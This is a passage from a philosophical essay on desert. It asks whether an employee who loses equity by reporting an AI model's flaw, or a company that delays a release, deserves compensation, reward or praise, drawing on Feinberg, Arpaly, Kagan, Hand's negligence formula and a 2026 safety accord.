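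Julian Lamont's version of the theory can rule out payment for pointless sacrifices. He holds that the idea of desert doesn't settle which activities merit payment. Societies have to decide that on other grounds, and they usually choose work that raises living standards. A society that wanted to pay for safety sacrifices would have to decide that lower AI risk was worth paying for. An engineer who gave up $5 million to protest a harmless feature would then have no claim, despite losing five times as much as the evaluator.

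Among people whose sacrifices did help, however, the one who lost most would still receive most, even if someone else had prevented far more harm while losing little. This seems unfair if the payment is a reward, but not if it is compensation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Wojciech Sadurski as an effort theorist, while Hurka counts him as a defender of compensation. The two descriptions are close if effort includes hardship. Sadurski also held that people must be responsible for whatever makes them deserving. The evaluator meets that condition because she chose to report the flaw. By contrast, Feinberg's garbage collector has a claim because his plight is not his fault.

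McLeod criticises compensation theories by pointing to people who like their work. A medical student who enjoys the training, the poverty and later the practice of medicine has borne no burden, so under Feinberg's theory she deserves no wage. The philosopher George Sher proposed that workers deserve pay because they set aside their own purposes to serve an employer's. This implies that a researcher who shares her employer's mission deserves less than a colleague who doesn't care about it. Sher replied that committed workers usually do better work and deserve more for that reason. McLeod answers that some don't, and gives the example of his father, who loathed selling insurance but was the best salesman in the region.

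McLeod concludes that a wage can have many grounds at once, including effort, results, working conditions, need, moral character and the terms of the contract. He gives no formula for combining them and admits that no employer could find out all the relevant facts. His criticism undermines Feinberg's general theory of wages but applies less to a claim about a single large loss, because the evaluator is still $1 million poorer however much she loves her job.

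For Hurka, the main difficulty with exact compensation is that it leaves workers no better off than if they had stayed at home. Most people think it is acceptable for a medical career to pay more than the cost of the training. Full repayment would likewise leave the evaluator no better off than if she had stayed silent, and a cautious colleague might conclude that reporting wasn't worth the trouble. But this concern is about incentives and doesn't show that she deserves more.

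### Losses that people choose

The evaluator could have kept her equity by staying quiet. Wigley (2006), in *Voluntary losses and wage compensation*, asks why anyone should compensate a worker for a burden she accepted voluntarily. Mountaineers and people who open failing restaurants also accept losses, and nobody owes them compensation. If workers have no claim to compensation for burdens they chose, the only reason to pay more for a hard job is to get someone to do it, which makes the extra pay an incentive.

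Wigley rejects three replies: that the worker acted under duress and so had no real choice, that her burden is her side of a mutual trade, and that she deserves the money. There is good reason to share his doubts about the third. If bearing a burden is enough to make someone deserving, the mountaineer deserves payment too. A defender can add that the burden must benefit other people. But if the benefit is part of what makes the worker deserving, it is unclear why the payment should equal her loss rather than the value of the benefit.

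Wigley's own answer is based on the employer's promise to make up for the burden. The worker would not have taken on the burden without that promise, so she isn't responsible for the loss, even though she agreed to the work. Lawyers call it detrimental reliance when someone acts on another's promise and ends up worse off.

Safety sacrifices rarely come with a promise like this. Nobody had offered to repay Kokotajlo, for example. In the invented case, if the company had promised its staff that nobody would lose money by reporting a flaw, and the evaluator came forward because of that promise, it owes her $1 million. If it had promised nothing, she has no claim under Wigley's argument.

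If the company made the promise but the evaluator would have spoken up anyway, she would have borne the loss even without the promise, so by Wigley's test she is responsible for it. The argument therefore has the odd result that the most conscientious employee has the weakest claim. The company should still pay her, because it ought to keep its word whether or not anyone relied on it. But her claim then comes from the promise itself, and if the promise was legally binding, she is also entitled to the money.

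Without a promise, a claim to compensation depends largely on how the loss came about. The evaluator chose to report the flaw, but she didn't choose to lose her equity, just as a person who walks home late at night hasn't agreed to be robbed. If the company cancelled her equity in retaliation, she has the same claim as anyone else who has been wronged. The company has no such claim for its $30 million, which it lost because customers couldn't buy a model that wasn't on sale.

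An argument from hypothetical consent might also help her. McLeod imagines a surgeon who operates on an unconscious accident victim and later sends a bill. The patient never agreed to pay but would have agreed if anyone could have asked, so the surgeon has a fair claim to payment. McLeod contrasts this with someone who tends a neighbour's garden uninvited while the neighbour is on holiday, and who might receive a reward but hasn't earned a wage.

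The people whom the flaw would have hurt are more like the patient than the neighbour. They had no chance to agree, and they would presumably have paid $1 million between them to avoid $120 million of harm. But while a surgeon can bill the patient, nobody can identify the people whom the evaluator protected, so the argument supports payment from public money better than it supports a claim against any individual. The argument for paying the company is weaker, because its own model was the danger.

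### Dollars or share of wealth

The company gave up far more dollars than the evaluator, but she gave up a far larger share of what she had.

Dollars are the obvious measure for compensation, because replacing a lost $1 million takes $1 million whether the person who lost it was rich or poor. But if sacrifice makes people deserving, dollars are the wrong measure. Feinberg wanted to make up for a hard life, and losing $1 million can ruin one person's retirement while another person barely notices.

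If compensation depended on a direct measure of hardship, a person who bore a loss cheerfully would receive less than someone who brooded over the same loss. Akkoyunlu-Wigley and Wigley, in *An Insurance-Based Model of Compensatory Wage Determination*, reject measuring a worker's loss by its effect on her utility, roughly how well off she is by her own judgment. They also reject tying her pay to her productivity, because luck influences productivity so much.

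The share of wealth a person gives up is easier to observe than the hardship it causes, but it gives strange results at the extremes. A junior employee who gives up $1,900 of her $2,000 in savings has lost 95% of them, while a founder who gives up half of a billion-dollar fortune has lost only 50%. The junior employee may well have shown more commitment, but it would be odd to pay her more. A reasonable compromise is to cap each person's compensation at their dollar loss and to pay first those who lost the largest share of what they had.

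Comparing her with the company is awkward in any case. Its $30 million loss was 1% of revenue, but at a 10% profit margin it would be a tenth of yearly profit. Whichever figure one uses, a company doesn't suffer hardship. If 30,000 people owned it equally and bore the whole loss, each would lose $1,000.

### Whether a company can deserve anything

People often speak as if companies can be deserving. McLeod's example is that Union Carbide deserves to be sued for its role in the 1984 Bhopal disaster, a gas leak in India that killed thousands. Feinberg saw no conceptual reason why only people could be deserving, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a beautiful ancient city can deserve preservation. If a company can deserve to be sued for carelessness, then presumably a company can also deserve thanks for preventing harm.

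A company is in one way a better candidate for desert than a city, because it can act for reasons. Its directors can hear that a model is dangerous, weigh the lost sales and vote for a delay. But a company has no welfare apart from that of the people connected with it. It might deserve trust, a good reputation or a government contract, but any benefit from money ends up with particular people, so anyone who argues for paying the company has to show that those people deserve it.

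People can deserve something only because of a fact about them. This principle, which the encyclopedia calls perhaps the least controversial in the field, causes difficulties here. An investor who bought shares after the delay neither decided on it nor lost anything by it. The directors made the decision but may have lost very little. Those who owned shares at the time lost money, though many of them may have opposed the delay or never heard of it.

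So even if the company made a real sacrifice, that doesn't mean it deserves $30 million. The directors may deserve credit for their decision, and the earlier shareholders may have some claim to compensation, but paying the company is a poor way to recognize the directors or compensate those shareholders.

### How closely a payment fits

Even when someone clearly deserves a payment, it can be too small or too large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple formula for how much value one person's life adds to the world, once desert counts:

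value = welfare − distance from deserved welfare

Welfare is a number for how good the person's whole life is for them. The distance is the absolute difference between that number and the welfare they deserve.

Suppose the evaluator and an executive at her company each deserve a welfare of 20. After losing her savings, the evaluator has 5, which is 15 less than she deserves, so the value of her outcome is 5 − 15 = −10. The executive has 100, which is 80 more than he or she deserves, so the value is 100 − 80 = 20. Raising the evaluator's welfare by 15 with a payment brings the value of her outcome to 20 − 0 = 20, an improvement of 30. The same increase for the executive leaves the value unchanged, at 115 − 95 = 20. Until people reach the level they deserve, each unit of welfare counts twice, because it makes their life better and also closes the gap. Beyond that level, each unit still makes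 their life better but widens the gap by the same amount, so the two effects cancel out.

The formula has a weakness when money is short. Suppose two evaluators each deserve 20 units and have none, and a fund can provide only 20. The total value is 0 whether the fund gives each of them 10 or gives all 20 to one. The formula therefore provides no reason to prefer the equal split, although the philosopher Eric Carlson holds that equally deserving people should share equally.

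Shelly Kagan's *The Geometry of Desert* (2012) offers a more refined theory. Kagan considers value only from the perspective of desert, setting aside the general good of higher welfare. For each person, he plots value against welfare on a curve that peaks at exactly the welfare they deserve, so on his theory overpaying makes things worse. For people who deserve good lives, however, giving too much is less bad than giving too little by the same amount, and this difference grows as they deserve more. If a fund can't tell exactly what the evaluator deserves, it should therefore guess high.

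Kagan also compares people with one another. If the executive has more than he deserves and nobody can change that, the evaluator should also have more than she deserves, until her position is as far below the peak of her curve as his is below the peak of his. Kagan's curves fall more gently past the peak for people who deserve more, so if she is more deserving than the executive, she needs a larger excess to fall the same distance.

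Nobody knows how to quantify what people deserve, so neither theory can determine how large a payment should be. But both show that a payment to someone who already has far more than they deserve is hard to justify on grounds of desert. Because welfare here means welfare over a whole life, that person could be a rich employee who has just lost $1 million.

### Doubts about desert

Some philosophers, including John Rawls, reject desert as the foundation for distributing income. Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people don't deserve their natural talents or their starting place in society, and that what they produce depends heavily on both.

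The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a strong form of this argument as clearly refuted. The usual refutation is that if people had to deserve whatever makes them deserving, they would also have to deserve the basis of that, and so on without end, so nobody could deserve anything, including gratitude or punishment. Hurka adds that Rawls mostly attacked the idea that income should match moral virtue, which defenders of economic desert don't hold. The encyclopedia still treats dependence on luck as a problem, especially for theories that reward productivity.

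Effort theorists have a better answer to Rawls. Wu argues that exerting effort is what counts, whatever one thinks about the ability to exert it. The same can apply to sacrifice: the evaluator didn't deserve the talent that got her the job, or the rise in the share price that made her equity worth $1 million, but giving up the equity was her own act. Who gets the chance to make such a sacrifice still depends on luck. A nurse who worries just as much about AI has no AI shares to give up. This counts against treating the size of a sacrifice as a measure of how deserving someone is, though it doesn't weaken the case for compensating the evaluator for her loss.

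T. M. Scanlon's scepticism is broader. He considers moral merit, effort, contribution and talent as grounds for deserving economic benefits, and concludes that claims to deserve them are either mistaken or really claims about some other kind of justice. A fair institution may give people different amounts under its rules, but something other than desert has to justify those rules. For example, a government could promise to repay employees who lose money by reporting dangerous flaws. The evaluator would then be entitled to her $1 million, and safety or fairness alone could justify the rule. Most supporters of payment could accept this without changing their position much.

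Napoletano (2024), in *Desert or dignity*, argues that nobody can deserve a wage, because a wage is one half of an exchange. If employees can deserve their pay, then a customer who buys seeds at a garden shop can deserve the seeds, and the shop owner can deserve the money, but people rarely talk this way. An employer could also deserve an employee's labour, so a firm that overpaid its staff would be the victim of an injustice. Timing is also a problem, because employees supposedly deserve a wage for having done the work, while employers would deserve the work for having paid the wage. Whichever comes first, the side that receives it hasn't yet done anything to deserve it.

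One reply is that work involves effort, sacrifice or contribution, while shopping usually doesn't. Napoletano answers that people contribute to others' lives in many ways without deserving an income for it. If contribution in general were enough, good parents and great friends might deserve to be rich. Counting only contributions made in a job would mean assuming, without argument, that jobs are special. Thomas Mulligan, who defends desert, is willing to accept that parenting and altruism might make people deserve income. Someone who agrees with him could easily extend this view to unpaid safety work.

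Napoletano instead explains unjust pay in terms of dignity. On this view, women engineers who earn less than men for the same work suffer an indignity, because the gap suggests that they aren't real engineers. This could also explain what is wrong with paying a company's safety testers less than equally skilled staff who build its products. The view doesn't imply that every low salary is unjust. Napoletano sees no injustice when a wealthy person with several good offers picks a job that pays less than others would. A safety researcher who turns down an AI company to work for a university could be in much the same position.

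Napoletano's argument covers the testing group's fee, the evaluator's salary and any bonus she and the company agreed in advance. It is much weaker against a reward for reporting the flaw if reporting it wasn't part of her job. Nobody bought the report from her, so the reward would not be one side of an exchange, and Napoletano accepts that rewards are the standard example of something people can deserve.

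## Whether cost makes an act more praiseworthy

In the invented case, the evaluator and the testing group reported the same flaw, but she lost $1 million by reporting it and the group lost nothing. Most people would admire her more, but people disagree about whether her loss adds to the moral credit she deserves or only makes that credit easier to see.

### Effort and sacrifice

A common view is that a good act deserves more credit the harder it is to do. Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, accepts this, other things being equal, and distinguishes two kinds of difficulty. An act can take great effort, or it can require a great sacrifice of the agent's interests. A soldier who jumps on a grenade to save her comrades may need little effort, but her sacrifice is very large. A tester who spends six months on full pay persuading reluctant managers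 to fix a flaw makes a great effort but sacrifices little.

In *Attributionism and Degrees of Praiseworthiness*, Miller uses this distinction to argue that people can deserve more praise for acting than for merely being willing to act. His example is Desmond Doss, an unarmed American medic who reportedly saved 75 men in one day at Okinawa in 1945. Wounds he received days later kept him from ever returning to full-time work. Miller imagines another Doss with the same attitudes, who breaks his leg on the way to the battlefield and spends the day in his tent. Attributionists, who hold that people are fundamentally responsible only for their attitudes, seem committed to praising both men equally. Miller finds that highly implausible, and thinks the real Doss deserves more praise because of his effort, his sacrifice or both.

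An attributionist can reply that actions merely reveal attitudes. Matthew Talbert argues this way about blame, holding that a pilot who missed the bombing of Dresden through illness, but fully shared the attitudes of those who flew, is as blameworthy as they are. Miller's example is also a poor test of cost, because one Doss saved 75 men and the other saved nobody, and Miller allows that the value of the outcome may matter too. A better test would compare people who do equal good at different cost.

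Murphy's *But Does It Hurt?* compares three donors who each increase their giving by $10,000 a year. Sally, who takes home $60,000, sells her car and moves to a smaller flat. Nora signs over the income from an inheritance and is no worse off. Brenda inherits an apartment building, moves in, gives away what she saves and earns, and ends up happier than before. Murphy thinks the three acts may be equally good but only Sally deserves the highest praise. If Sally's act were better because it hurt her, harming an innocent person could improve an act, and Murphy can't see how it could. Retributivists think punishment is right partly because it harms the guilty, but Sally isn't guilty of anything.

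Murphy's view fits the invented case well. The two reports contained the same warning, so they were equally good, and judges awarding a prize for the year's most useful safety work could ignore any personal loss involved. Judges giving an award for character would have to consider the evaluator's loss.

Murphy adds a version in which Sally doesn't foresee how much worse off she will be and permanently resents it. She gives the same amount but seems to deserve less praise. The case doesn't show whether this is because of her lack of foresight or her resentment. Miller gives a reason to think that foresight matters by itself. Someone killed by a truck while driving a patient to hospital hasn't sacrificed his life for the patient, because he had no idea that the trip might kill him. Similarly, if the evaluator had expected her company to thank her and it had cancelled her equity instead, the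 company would have wronged her, but she wouldn't have made a sacrifice in Miller's sense.

### When a better person finds it easy

Suppose two evaluators each lose $1 million by reporting a flaw. One decides in a minute, while the other loses sleep over the decision for a month because he had planned to buy a boat with the money. If difficulty makes an act more praiseworthy, the second evaluator deserves more praise, even though he found the decision harder only because he cared less about the people at risk.

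Arpaly holds in *Moral Worth* that people are more praiseworthy the stronger the moral concern that led them to act. Cost is evidence of concern, because the more someone cares about something, the more it takes to stop them from acting for its sake. Arpaly compares a woman who would help others even while severely depressed, one who helps only when no serious problem is on her mind, and one who gives to charity on a whim because her credit card happens to be near the bed. All three act for moral reasons, but the first cares most.

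Arpaly contrasts the depressed woman with Kant's misanthropic philanthropist, who has to force himself to do good even at the happiest of times. Her struggle shows how much she cares, while his usually shows that he is half-hearted. The evaluator who wanted the boat is more like the philanthropist.

Hesitation doesn't always show a lack of concern. Miller imagines Doss longing to leave the battlefield and go home to his wife. That wish is good, and he deserves more credit for resisting it to save more men. An evaluator who hesitates because her equity would have paid for her son's medical care is in much the same position.

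If cost is only evidence of how much someone cares, an act that costs little can be as praiseworthy as one that costs a lot. The testers in the outside group might have given up their savings too, but they never had to choose. The evaluator's report shows that she cared enough to lose $1 million, whereas theirs shows only that they cared enough to do a paid job properly. Cost therefore indicates the least that someone cares, and they could care far more.

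Maslen, Savulescu and Hunt (2019), in *Praiseworthiness and Motivational Enhancement*, count cost as one of the grounds for praise and not merely as evidence. They wanted to know whether people deserve less praise for an achievement if a drug made the work feel easier. They require that the person acted voluntarily, and their account of how much praise is due then comes roughly to this:

praise = (cost + strength of commitment) × value of the goal

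Commitment here means how firmly someone puts the goal ahead of other things. Pursuing a worthless goal deserves no praise, as on Hurka's formula, but an effortless act can still deserve praise if the person is strongly committed to its goal. Maslen and colleagues also judge the value of a goal against what the person was able to achieve. A junior tester who does the most valuable thing she can may therefore be as praiseworthy as a chief executive who stops a dangerous launch.

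On their account, people also deserve credit for making a good act easier for themselves, as when a student removes distractions before studying. A developer could similarly give an outside board the power to block releases, long before it has a lucrative model to release. When the board later blocks one, the executives need no courage, but they deserve credit for having given up the power to overrule it. Needless hardship deserves no extra credit. Maslen and colleagues describe a scientist who insists on working out a treatment for a deadly virus by hand when a calculating tool would make success far more likely, and call the choice reckless.

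### Three developers, one delay

Three hypothetical companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, find the same flaw in similar models. Each delays its release by six weeks and forgoes $30 million in sales. Alder's directors delay because they don't want anyone to get hurt, Birch's because they want the company to be known as the careful one, and Cedar's because they are afraid of lawsuits.

Kant described a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Arpaly agrees with Kant that the grocer does the right thing, but she thinks he deserves little praise, because his reason has nothing to do with what makes fair prices right. In her view, people are praiseworthy for a right act only if they did it for the reasons that make it right. *Saints, heroes, sages, and villains* (Markovits, 2012) begins from much the same thesis. The public was equally safe in all three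 cases, but only Alder's directors pass this test. Birch's are in the grocer's position. Cedar's also fail, because they acted on account of the cost to Cedar, even though liability law exists to protect the public.

A person can act for the right reasons without believing that she is doing right. Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is theft and therefore wrong. On her reading, Huck can't turn Jim in because he has come to see Jim as a person like himself. An executive might likewise believe that she owes her shareholders a prompt launch, yet be unable to approve it because people would be hurt. She deserves credit for refusing even if she attributes her refusal to weak nerves.

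Wanting to do right isn't enough to make an act praiseworthy either. Arpaly imagines an extremist who refrains from killing a woman only because she belongs to his own ethnic group, and who sincerely thinks morality requires this. A director who would delay a model to protect fellow citizens, but not to protect foreigners, has a milder form of the same fault.

A company that forgoes $30 million in sales may not end up worse off. Suppose Cedar expected a 20% chance of paying $200 million in damages if it released the model on time. The delay then saved it $40 million on average, $10 million more than the sales it lost, so the delay wasn't a costly safety contribution. The same is true of Alder's delay if Alder faced the same law. Alder's directors would still deserve praise for their motive, but outsiders would have trouble recognizing it, since a selfish company would also have delayed. Cost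 is most useful as evidence of motive when a company acts against its self-interest, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms and lost a contract.

Boards have mixed motives, and directors can vote for the same delay for different reasons. One test of a company's motives is whether it would still have delayed if it had no lawsuits to fear and no good publicity to gain. Another is how it behaves under pressure. A company that is careful only while it leads the market resembles a person who helps others only when she has no problems of her own.

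The three companies' motives matter for a reward, but much less for compensation or an incentive.

Markovits thinks people can be morally admirable in ways other than acting for the right reasons. She treats heroism and saintliness as further ideals that her thesis about moral worth doesn't capture. This may explain the reaction to the evaluator. A tester in the outside group could have reported the flaw for exactly the same reasons, and so with the same moral worth, but people would call only the evaluator's act heroic.

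### Beyond the call of duty

Heroism was also the subject of J. O. Urmson's 1958 essay "Saints and Heroes". Pybus summarises its argument in a 1982 reply, also titled *'Saints and Heroes'*. Traditional moral theories sort acts into duties, permissible acts and wrong acts. Volunteering as a doctor in a plague-ridden city fits none of these categories. It isn't a duty, because nobody could reproach other doctors for staying at home, but it deserves moral praise, so it is more than permissible. Urmson therefore added the supererogatory, meaning acts that are morally good but more than duty requires. He thought of duty as the minimum that people need to live together, which others can demand like a debt. His saints and heroes may overcome fear and self-interest, but they may also act effortlessly, so an act can go beyond duty without being hard.

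Pybus denies that any acts go beyond duty. To praise someone morally, she argues, is to say that this is how people ought to be, and anyone who calls self-sacrifice a moral ideal but sees no obligation to pursue it is confused. She means that everyone should have the courage that leads to heroic acts, though it will show itself in different ways. Not every doctor should leave for the plague city, since the rest of the world would then have none. An agoraphobe who does an elderly neighbour's shopping is as brave as the soldier who throws himself on a grenade. By this standard, people who praise the evaluator have to be as brave as they can in their own situations, which for some might mean objecting in a meeting.

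Pybus's argument is less convincing when two people are in the same situation. Suppose a colleague had the same test results as the evaluator, also stood to lose $1 million, and kept quiet. Pybus thinks people ought to be as brave as humanly possible, which seems to imply that the colleague failed in his duty. Many would find that too harsh. Arpaly suggests a compromise for the graver case of hiding Jews from the Nazis. Hiding them may have been a duty, but it took such rare moral concern that people who failed to do it showed hardly any indifference and deserve little blame. Similarly, the colleague may have had a duty to report the flaw without deserving much blame for his silence, and the evaluator can deserve high praise for doing no more than her duty.

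Simpler cases show that an act beyond duty isn't always more praiseworthy than one duty requires. Murphy points out that someone who has promised a kidney to a stranger is normally obliged to donate it, and that the donation is still among the best things a person can do. A small favour to a stranger goes beyond duty but isn't among the morally best acts.

Even if a developer had a duty to delay a dangerous model, its directors may deserve praise for deciding to do so. The duty is a stronger objection to paying them than to praising them, since people don't expect a reward for repaying a debt.

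### From praise to money

If Feinberg is right that people deserve prizes and the like only as expressions of approval, praise could be all that anyone deserves for making AI safer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists one of his examples, a researcher who deserves an expression of gratitude for perfecting a serum that prevents a disease. The gratitude could be expressed with a letter, a medal or a cheque.

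Miller tentatively suggests that a sacrifice calls for a kind of moral compensation, and that people praise heroes as a substitute for repayment because they know they can't truly repay them. If he is right, this counts in favour of paying the evaluator, because there is less reason to settle for a substitute when repayment is possible. Doss received the Medal of Honor because nobody could restore his health, but someone could pay the evaluator $1 million.

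Money can also express esteem, in which case the amount needn't match the loss. Suppose a professional society gives the evaluator $20,000 and a public citation. She is still $980,000 short, but that doesn't make it a bad award, because making up the rest is the purpose of compensation. Without a citation, a cheque could look like a fee or, if it came from her employer, like hush money. It would be a mistake to give Birch's directors an award for concern about the public, because they were thinking of their reputation.

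Gratitude, unlike praise, comes from the people who benefited. Anyone can admire Doss, but the men he saved have a special reason to thank him. In Miller's everyday example, two friends promise to help someone move house, and one falls ill. Both were willing, but the person moving owes special gratitude to the friend who spent the day carrying boxes. That person should usually give something in return, such as dinner or help with the friend's next move. They don't owe an hourly wage, which would treat a favour as a job, and they don't need to work out what the help was worth.

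The evaluator's beneficiaries are much harder to find. If the $120 million of harm would have fallen evenly on 60 million users, she saved each of them $2, which it would be absurd to collect. A government could thank her on their behalf, as the United States did when it honoured Doss. But taxpayers who have no choice about contributing aren't expressing gratitude themselves, and some of the people whom safer AI protects live in other countries or aren't born yet. A single government would therefore be returning a favour that it only partly owed, which is a reason for governments to share the cost but hardly justifies all of them refusing to pay.

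Her employer may also owe her thanks. If the report saved the company from ruinous lawsuits, the company benefited too, and it is much easier to identify than 60 million users.

People usually feel grateful for goodwill as well as for results. The people Cedar protected are better off because of its decision, but they have little reason to thank its directors, who were thinking only about lawsuits.

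### Whether full compensation defeats itself

Suppose a public fund pays the evaluator $1 million because she lost $1 million. The payment makes up for her loss, so if the loss was the reason for paying her, that reason has apparently disappeared. The fund could ask for the money back, but then she would have lost $1 million again and have the same claim.

This isn't a serious problem for compensation, because a payment that makes up for a loss satisfies the claim. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a government has withheld too much tax from someone's pay, and throughout March that person deserves a refund on 1 April. By 2 April the taxpayer is no longer out of pocket, but nobody would conclude that the refund was a mistake.

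Rewards are harder to defend. If the evaluator was more praiseworthy than the testing group because of what she lost, she may no longer seem so once the fund has made up her loss.

The best reply is that credit depends on the cost the evaluator accepted when she acted. Maslen and colleagues measure cost by the loss a person could expect, which is its size multiplied by its probability. When the evaluator filed her report, she was almost sure she would lose $1 million, and later compensation doesn't change that. Kokotajlo's case supports this. If he thought there was an even chance that OpenAI would cancel his $1.7 million in equity, he accepted an expected loss of $850,000. He kept the equity, but he deserves no less credit for refusing to sign.

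Miller agrees that the loss must be one the person expected, but he thinks the actual loss matters too. People may reasonably give more praise to someone who actually gives up what she was willing to give up. If so, full compensation would slightly reduce the credit an evaluator deserves. But suppose two evaluators accepted the same loss and a year later one of them unexpectedly got her money back. It would be strange to admire her less from then on. People might feel sorrier for the one who was still poor, but sympathy is a reason to compensate her and doesn't show that she is more praiseworthy. An actual loss can also be better evidence of willingness to sacrifice than a risk, since someone who is ready in theory to lose her savings may back down when the company's lawyers contact her.

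The reply fails if she could count on the payment. Suppose the law guarantees full repayment to anyone who loses equity by reporting a dangerous flaw, and the evaluator is certain that the government will pay. Her expected financial loss is then zero, so she can't earn credit for accepting it. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the government won't pay, her expected financial loss is $100,000. She might also lose friends or get a reputation for being difficult, and money doesn't easily make up for either. Even if she lost nothing by reporting, she could deserve praise for acting out of concern for the public, though others would find it harder to tell how much she cared.

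It also matters who arranged the protection. Maslen and colleagues contrast an athlete who chooses to take a motivational drug with a team whose coach puts it in their breakfast. The athlete's choice can show commitment, but the team made no choice. Similarly, an engineer might accept a lower salary in return for a contract that protects her equity if she ever reports a danger. She would then lose less by reporting, but she gave up salary for that protection, which shows that she took the possibility seriously. An employee whose company gives everyone the same protection can't claim credit for it.

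A promised payment is justified differently, because the evaluator is entitled to it under the law, just as Wigley's workers have a claim to the compensation their employers promised. A colleague who files an identical report out of spite towards a manager is equally entitled to it. Nobody is entitled to an unexpected payment, so whoever gives one as a reward may give it to the evaluator and not the colleague.

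If unexpected payments happen often, people come to expect them. Suppose a fund has fully repaid eight of the last ten people who lost money by reporting a flaw. The next person with $1 million at stake can expect to lose about $200,000, and so needs less courage to speak up than the first one did. The fund would then have less courage to reward, but few people would object, since the reports matter more to the public than having people to admire.

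## Whether those who create a risk can deserve reward for reducing it

The evaluator reported a danger that other people had created. Rewarding her employer is harder to justify, because it built the model that posed the danger. Giving the company $30 million for the delay looks like paying a factory to stop poisoning a river.

The factory's owner has no right to poison anyone, so if his neighbours pay him to stop, they are buying what he already owed them. Payment also rewards the wrong factories, since the dirtiest can ask for the most and a clean one has no dumping to give up. A town known for paying might attract factories that pollute in order to be paid to stop. Similarly, a developer could train a dangerous model, hold it back and ask for compensation, while a rival that had decided never to train such a model would get nothing.

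The owner's lack of a right counts most heavily against compensation. A burglar who gives up burglary has no claim to the income he loses. It also counts against a reward, since people don't normally reward a debtor for paying a debt. It matters less for an incentive, which only has to change behaviour. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, the river would end up equally clean whichever side the law favoured. Suppose dumping saves the factory $30 million and does $120 million of harm. If the neighbours have a right to clean water, the factory stops, because compensating them would cost more than dumping saves. If the factory has a right to dump, the neighbours can pay it $50 million to stop, and both sides gain.

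Paying a polluter can work, but Coase's argument doesn't establish whether the polluter or the people harmed should have the right, and that determines who ends up richer. Bargaining is also expensive when 60 million users have $2 each at stake.

Employees are in a different position from the company. The evaluator drew a salary from a business that creates risk, but she hadn't caused the model's faults, and her job was to find them. An engineer who wrote the flawed part and then reported it would have a weaker claim to a reward, because people ought to admit their mistakes. But if the company cancelled his equity in retaliation, his claim to compensation would be as strong as hers.

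### Four baselines

The objection assumes that the company owed the public the delay. Whether it did depends on which baseline one uses.

Suppose that releasing the model on time would have done $125 million of harm. A quick patch would have taken two weeks, cost $10 million in sales and cut the harm to $45 million. The company chose the full delay, which cost $30 million and cut the harm to $5 million. Suppose also that no law covers this kind of flaw, and that most rivals would have settled for the quick patch.

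| Baseline | What the company owed | Harm prevented beyond that | Sales forgone beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|
| No development | Never to build the model | None, and it still causes $5 million | None that it had a right to |
| Current law | Nothing | $120 million | $30 million |
| Industry practice | The quick patch | $40 million | $20 million |
| A reasonable developer | The full delay | None | None |

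The company did the same thing in every row, but its contribution ranges from $120 million to less than nothing.

Someone who thinks nobody should build such models will choose the first row, where the company still owes the public $5 million after the delay. The model may also do a lot of good, but its users pay for that, and the people it harms may not be users. But the same standard would deny carmakers any credit for better brakes, since no car would crash if nobody made cars. The standard is more plausible for a technology that could kill people who never agreed to it.

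Everyone can look up current law, so a company that relies on it knows in advance what it owes. But legislators are usually slow to deal with new technology, and a company can lobby to keep the law weak. If the company then gets credit for everything it does beyond the law's requirements, its lobbying has made its later safety work look more generous.

Measuring a company's contribution against industry practice rewards the best company in a careless industry. If rivals stopped patching flaws, the company's measured contribution would rise from $40 million to $120 million without any change in its behaviour. An American court refused to accept common practice as the standard in the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932. Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be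 too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

Hand later gave a rough test of what a reasonable person would do. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he wrote that a precaution is due if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss:

B < P × L

The harm figures in the invented case are already weighted by probability. The quick patch costs $10 million and prevents $80 million of harm, so the company is obliged to make it. Extending the patch into the full delay costs another $20 million and prevents another $40 million of harm, so the company is obliged to do that too. If a further week would cost $8 million and remove the last $5 million of harm, a reasonable developer would skip it.

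If developers owe every precaution that is worth its cost, then rewarding them for going beyond their duty means rewarding precautions that aren't worth it. A public fund that paid for the extra week of testing would spend $8 million to avoid $5 million of harm. The company could still earn a reward for benefits the calculation leaves out, such as showing its rivals that a longer test is possible.

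Hand's test works less well for the evaluator. Her report cost her $1 million and prevented far more harm than that, so by the formula she had to make it. Most people think morality can demand only so much of one person, and that losing most of her savings is near or past that limit. A company has no retirement savings to lose, so it makes sense to hold companies to the reasonable-developer standard and ask less of their staff.

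An incentive, unlike a deserved reward, should be judged against what the company would have done without it. If the company would have released the model on schedule, the payment bought a delay, even though the company already owed that delay. Governments sometimes pay people to do what they ought to do because forcing them would take too long, and they can do this without pretending that the people deserve the money.

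### When a company promises more

A developer can also raise its own baseline by making a promise. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding", with four layers of controls and auditing that include outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The commitments are voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

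Suppose an outside audit costs $5 million. A company that paid for one in August 2026 had not promised anyone it would, whereas a company that signed the Accord in September and then pays for an audit is keeping a promise. The second company's audit may prevent just as much harm, but that company has a weaker claim to a reward.

The company in the invented case didn't sign the Accord, so it would break no promise by skipping the audit. But once six of the largest firms have auditors, industry practice has changed, and a smaller firm without one looks careless. The law may change too. The Accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Within a few years, an audit that is now generous could be compulsory.

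David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and Amodei disagreed about how much the Accord settles. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start". As Basu summarizes it, the Accord doesn't oblige a company to hold back a dangerous model, so a costly delay would still go beyond what the Accord requires, though perhaps not beyond what a reasonable developer owes.

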